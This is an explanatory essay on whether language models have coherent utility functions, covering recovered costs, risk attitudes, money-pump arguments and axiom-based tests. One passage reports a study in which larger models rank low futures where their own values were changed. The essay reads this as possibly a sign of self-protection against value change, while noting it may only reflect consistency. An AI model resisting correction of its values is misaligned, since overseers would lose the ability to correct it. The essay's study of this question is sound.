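Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferral 0.5. To minimise the expected penalty, a model should diagnose the illness if its probability is above 50%, rule it out if the probability is below 12.5%, and defer in between. If the penalty for a missed illness is 10, it should rule the illness out only below 5%. A model that defers when it puts the risk at 8% therefore behaves as if missed illnesses carry a very large penalty. The researchers estimated the ratios between the penalties with a logit model, which allows for noise in the same way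 as Bradley–Terry.

The researchers also asked each model which costs it would use. The table shows how often each model chose the lowest-cost option under the costs it stated and under the costs recovered from its decisions. For the last column, the researchers supplied the correct probability in the prompt and estimated the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Recovered costs | Recovered costs, correct probability supplied |
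|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

The recovered costs describe every model's decisions better than its stated costs do. The models usually said a missed illness was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. When the researchers asked for the costs for a specific patient, the match between stated costs and decisions rose to 60.4% for Llama, almost as good as with its recovered costs, but stayed at 28.0% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

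The comparison favours the recovered costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. In some tasks, the models also deferred almost every time, so a cost function that gives deferral a very low cost predicts their decisions easily, as the rule "always defer" would. The scores would be more informative if they were reported alongside how often each model made its most common decision.

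Supplying a probability made the models defer less and substantially changed the weights on errors inferred from their choices, even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate. If a model had fixed priorities, repeating its own estimate back to it shouldn't change how it weighs errors. The inferred weights therefore describe how a model decides with a particular prompt, and they may not apply to another.

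Yamin and colleagues tested this by using the recovered costs to predict the effect of changing the prompt. When they told the models which costs to use, the predicted improvement correlated with the actual one at 0.56. The prediction assumed that the models would adopt the new costs exactly, which they often didn't. GPT-5's recovered cost ratios moved away from the target in a quarter of settings with minimal reasoning and an eighth with high reasoning. When they supplied correct probabilities and assumed that the costs would stay the same, the prediction failed, with a correlation of −0.26.

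Both correlations rose, to 0.91 and 0.75, when the researchers used costs estimated after the change. Those figures show that a cost function can summarise the new decisions, but they aren't forecasts, because the researchers needed the new decisions to calculate them.

### Risk in investment choices

Buchanan and Foster recovered a utility function from choices between investment portfolios, with more orderly results. They assume that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

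V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a positive β means that the chooser dislikes risk. Take a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Writing the percentages as decimals, the riskier portfolio adds 0.07 to the return and 0.0419 to the term in brackets. A chooser should therefore take it if β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67, and otherwise choose the safer one.

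All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees, so an investor could get a different portfolio depending on which company's model she asked. The models ranked portfolios consistently and almost always preferred one with a higher return and lower risk. Within this task, then, a utility with a single parameter for risk predicts a model's choices well.

The utilities are a less reliable guide to how firmly the model will choose. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. If their utilities are close, this can reverse the choice. Utilities fitted to pairs may therefore predict less well when a model chooses from a longer list, as a financial adviser usually would.

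Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have particular values of β, and its later choices matched the targets closely. Training can thus give a model a utility function that governs its choices in a narrow task. They caution that this function may not describe the model's choices outside that task, just as people's attitudes to risk differ from one area of life to another. A model trained to be cautious with portfolios might still recommend a risky operation.

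## Is a utility function the right description of a language model?

A utility function with a single parameter predicts a model's portfolio choices well, but a model's ranking of lives saved barely affects how well it writes when the writing is meant to save those lives. Researchers draw different conclusions from such results, partly because they disagree about what a utility function is supposed to describe.

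### Three readings of the same choices

Mazeika and colleagues are realists about language models' values, in that they hold that models have value systems that shape their decisions. They argue that independently sampled answers would be unlikely to fit together unless something in the model connected them. They take their linear probes as direct evidence of internal utilities, similar to those researchers have observed in other species. If this is right, developers should change the utilities themselves and not only the outputs. As a case study, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly whose members were based on US census data. They report that this reduced the model's political bias, even in new scenarios.

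Realists claim that values shape decisions, so it should count against them if a model's ranking made no difference to decisions with consequences, if altering its internal utilities left its choices unchanged, or if its choices stopped making sense when the outcomes varied slightly. Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks and the value ladders of Ajayi and colleagues provide evidence of this kind, though neither is conclusive.

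On the instrumental view, a utility function is a summary of choices and is only as good as its predictions. Economists often write this way. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) calls choices rationalisable if some utility function would produce them, and notes that many different functions may fit the same finite set of choices. The instrumental view doesn't require the model to consult any of them. The evidence against a utility function would be failed predictions, or a rival summary, such as several rankings or a rule of thumb, that predicts better without being more complicated. Proof that the model had no goals would make no difference. But if we don't know why a summary works, we have little reason to expect it to work in untested situations.

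Sceptics deny that a model has one set of preferences to describe. Ajayi and colleagues trace a version of this view to Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who see a language model as a superposition of many possible characters with no stable identity. On this view, the prompt brings out one character along with its preferences. For instance, a single model produced very different utilities when it played different politicians. Other sceptics suspect that the model has no ranking until someone asks, and constructs each answer from whatever the prompt suggests.

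Sceptics should change their minds if one ranking persisted across characters, tasks and long conversations, especially if the same internal representation produced the choices each time. But a model could construct its answers on the spot and still have preferences. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to arrive at a certain ranking when comparing two options. He compares this to a calculator, which has a procedure for working out any sum without storing them all. A model could have preferences in this sense if its procedure gave the same ranking each time.

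The characters may also be stable. Ajayi and colleagues cite studies in which a model's personas correspond to lasting internal representations. A realist could therefore attribute the values to the assistant character instead of the whole network. That would be enough for many safety purposes, since the assistant is what most people use, but it would tell us little about how the model behaves when a prompt or a long conversation brings out a different character.

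### Coherence without goals

A program that compares two gifts by name and always picks the one that comes first in the alphabet would pick a bicycle over a kayak and a kayak over a parrot. Its choices would be complete and transitive, and fitted utilities would predict every held-out pair, even though the program doesn't want any of the gifts. Any rule that gives each outcome a score and picks the higher one will pass the same tests, because the scores form a utility function.

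A language model might follow a more sophisticated rule of this kind. It could estimate how strongly people would endorse each outcome and pick the one with more support. If its estimates were accurate, its choices would be decisive and rarely form cycles. A probe could probably recover the estimates from its activations, and other companies' models would have similar ones. All of this would become more pronounced as models got better at predicting people. These are the same trends that Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the emergence of values. (If a model instead predicted majority votes on each pair, it could reproduce the cycles that Condorcet described.)

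Their results on patience are similarly ambiguous. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, where value falls quickly at first and more slowly later, and did not fit an exponential one. Such curves emerge in larger models, and Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that these models give considerable weight to the future. But people also discount the future hyperbolically, as the researchers note, so a model that imitated human answers would produce the same curve.

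They also tested whether models object to having their values changed, by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models were more inclined to rank such a future low when the flipped preference was a strong one. Consistency alone could explain this, though it looks like a motive for self-protection. Anyone who judges curing malaria far better than getting a kayak will probably also judge it bad to become someone who prefers the kayak. Mazeika and colleagues say their result doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

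An agent with goals would also make coherent choices, so this doesn't show that models have no goals. But coherence is weak evidence for goals if a good predictor of human opinion would be just as coherent. To tell which description fits a model better, researchers need cases where an agent with goals would act differently from a predictor of human opinion.

### How a cycle of preferences can cost money

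A more ambitious argument holds that capable agents will have coherent preferences, because agents with incoherent ones can be made to pay for nothing. Gustafsson illustrates how this can happen with an academic negotiating a job in 1955. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, she prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the difference in salary is now large. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges her $20 for each change until she has the full professorship again.

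| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full professorship | assistant professorship | $20 |
| 2 | assistant professorship | associate professorship | $40 |
| 3 | associate professorship | full professorship | $60 |

Every trade gives her a contract she prefers, yet she ends up with the one she started with and $60 less. This cycle of trades is called a money pump, and the dean can repeat it.

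The simple version fails if she knows about all three offers in advance. She can see that the second trade would lead to the third, which would return her to the full professorship. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she stops after the first trade.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now asks her to pay $20 at the start to keep the full professorship and end the negotiation. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship for free, and if she refuses that too, he offers the assistant professorship for free. She could keep her original contract at no cost by refusing all three. But she reasons backwards:

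- At the last offer, she would take the assistant professorship, because she prefers it to the full one.
- At the second offer, she would therefore take the associate professorship, because she prefers it to the assistant one.
- At the first offer, refusing would therefore leave her with the associate professorship. She prefers the full one even at a cost of $20, so she pays.

Foresight doesn't help her, and a longer version of the scheme can cost her more than a million dollars. She could avoid the loss by resolving to refuse every offer, but at the last one she would have to turn down a contract she prefers. Gustafsson concludes that her preferences are irrational. He doesn't claim that her first payment is a mistake, given those preferences.

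This argument covers only cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't justify transitivity as a whole, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. For example, it doesn't apply to a coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one.

Gustafsson extends the argument to her with three gambles, in which the number of lumps depends on which of three events occurs.

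| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Gamble 2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble 3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in the first event, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 in the third, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 in the second. Each pair ties in the other events. If she prefers a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse than another, her preferences over the gambles form a cycle, and the money pump works again. This extension to the whole of transitivity assumes that her preferences are complete, which requires a separate argument.

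### Why the argument for completeness is weaker

A traditional defence of completeness is that people make choices in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions this defence but lists several theorists who deny that rationality requires completeness, including Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, calls this defence a bad argument.

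A money pump for completeness would be a better argument. The owner of the Fabergé egg has no preference between the egg and her lost wedding album, even if one of them comes with a small cost. If someone offers to swap her egg for the album, and then offers to swap it back if she pays a dollar, she might accept both trades and lose the dollar, since she has no preference against either. But her preferences don't require her to accept. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up trading the album for the egg and gaining nothing.

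Thornley argues that she can avoid any risk of loss by never choosing something she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, she would therefore refuse the egg minus a dollar. She loses nothing by refusing, since she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

The policy also never forces her to act against a preference, if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she turned down the egg to choose between two other options, and the policy rules out one of them because it is worse than the egg. If the remaining option were worse than the one ruled out, then by transitivity both would be worse than the egg, and with foresight she would have kept the egg.

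Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme that is meant to force her to pay. She owns the egg and receives up to four offers.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps the egg and pays $1 | receives offer 2 |
| 2 | keeps the egg and pays $2 | receives offer 3 |
| 3 | swaps the egg for the album | receives offer 4 |
| 4 | swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | keeps the egg for free |

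He assumes she is cautious, meaning that she accepts an offer if refusing it could lead to something worse than accepting it and couldn't lead to anything better. At offer 4, she might choose either option. At offer 3, refusing might leave her with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, or with the egg, which is no better, so she would take the album. At offer 2, she might again choose either option. Refusing offer 1 might therefore leave her with the egg minus $2 or with the album. The first is worse than the egg minus $1 and the second is no better, so she pays the dollar.

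Thornley's policy defeats this scheme too. If she refuses offer 1, the policy forbids her to pay $2 at offer 2, because she has already turned down paying $1. If she refuses the free album at offer 3, she can't pay for it at offer 4. Under the policy, then, if she refuses offer 1 she ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing, so she has no reason to pay the $1.

The dispute is about whether earlier offers should affect later choices. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available matter. He treats past offers as sunk costs, so he thinks the owner can't rationally rule out paying for the album at offer 4. This is a serious reply for a theory of rationality, but it is less relevant to predictions about AI, because a system that follows the policy doesn't lose money even if the policy breaks one of Gustafsson's principles. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in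 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, side with Thornley and cite a formal rule by Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences in a similar way.

The policy applies only to someone who has already turned down the egg, so it isn't a new preference for the album over the egg minus a dollar. If she had never been offered the egg without the dollar loss, she could choose either the album or the egg minus a dollar. A utility function over the two outcomes can't express this difference, because it gives each outcome the same number whatever came before.

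### From rational agents to language models

Thornley shows that the theorems AI safety writers have often cited don't establish that every agent without a utility function will waste resources. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem specifies which preferences a utility function can represent, and doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, apply to beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does imply that policies which don't maximise expected utility are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

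A critic commenting on the essay offered a short theorem about an agent that names a price for every switch between two states of the world. If no series of switches can bring the agent back to its starting point at a net cost, its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepts the theorem, but naming a price for every switch already assumes completeness. More importantly, both agree that it takes a separate argument to show that an AI will be goal-directed at all.

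Money-pump arguments thus give a capable agent a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences and a much weaker reason to fill its preferential gaps. They don't show that a given language model has a utility function, because they assume an agent that has preferences and can lose something it cares about. A model in a forced-choice experiment answers each question separately and doesn't own the items it chooses between, so it loses nothing by giving cyclic answers.

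The arguments become more relevant when a model buys and sells things. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who constructed money pumps and Dutch books against language models. A company whose shopping agent lost money this way would have a reason to fix it. The fix might remove cyclical preferences among flights and hotel rooms, but it wouldn't necessarily change how the model compares a horse with a rise in interest rates. Removing exploitable patterns also isn't the same as maximising expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Bales, note that maximising expected utility can have considerable drawbacks and limited benefits.

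### Testing and training models on the axioms

Andrews proposes using the axioms of rational choice directly to evaluate and train models. Researchers would generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers and calculate a penalty that is zero when some utility function or set of beliefs could explain them all. They wouldn't need correct answers or human ratings. The axioms are necessary and sufficient for such an explanation to exist, so if a model's answers satisfy them, no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by that standard.

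For beliefs, the penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. The two $1 stakes add up to $2, so the penalty is 0.10.

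For preferences, the model spends a budget at different prices. Suppose that it has $12 each time and makes these purchases:

| Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Apples bought | Oranges bought | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 2 | 5 | $9 |
| $2 | $1 | 5 | 2 | $9 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and had $3 left over. If more fruit is always better, no utility function can explain both purchases. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 75% of the budget, so the model's efficiency score is 0.75 and its penalty is 0.25. A third test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investment choices. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

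Older models already do well on simple versions of the budget test. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3.5's average efficiency scores were above 0.997, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But the tasks had only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that models followed the axioms much less closely when the prompt assigned them a role, such as biotechnology expert.

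Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that its answers as a forecaster and as a shopper should agree. Different wordings of the same problem should still get consistent answers. The tests are therefore useful on all three views of language models, but passing them doesn't settle which view is right, because the experimenter chose whose preferences to test by assigning the role.

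Coherence also doesn't make a model's values good. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, so the penalties can only supplement other methods. Training for coherence could even make a dangerous model more effective by helping it pursue a bad aim consistently. It would also weaken one argument for realism, because coherence that developers trained into a model is poor evidence that its values emerged on their own.

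### Values that don't share a scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, and that a utility function leaves this out. They also argue that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They are mainly concerned with how developers should represent human values when training AI, but their point about incommensurability also applies to a model's values.

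Decision theorists can represent such preferences with several utility functions at once. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls this the dominant approach. The owner of the egg might have one function for money and one for memories:

| | Money | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 0 |
| Egg and $1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Album | 1 | 10 |

Suppose she prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. She then prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but doesn't rank either against the album. No single utility function can represent this pattern. It also differs from the mixtures Chawla and colleagues fitted, in which the chooser draws a complete ranking before each answer and so always has a preference when answering.

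*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting human preferences to train AI, because it makes people choose between two options and doesn't let them say that the options are incomparable. The paper warns that a fully rational person may then look as if she reasons imperfectly. The same could happen to a language model that is forced to choose.

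Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to satisfy someone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. Developers could then specify what a good assistant does without first placing every outcome on a single scale.
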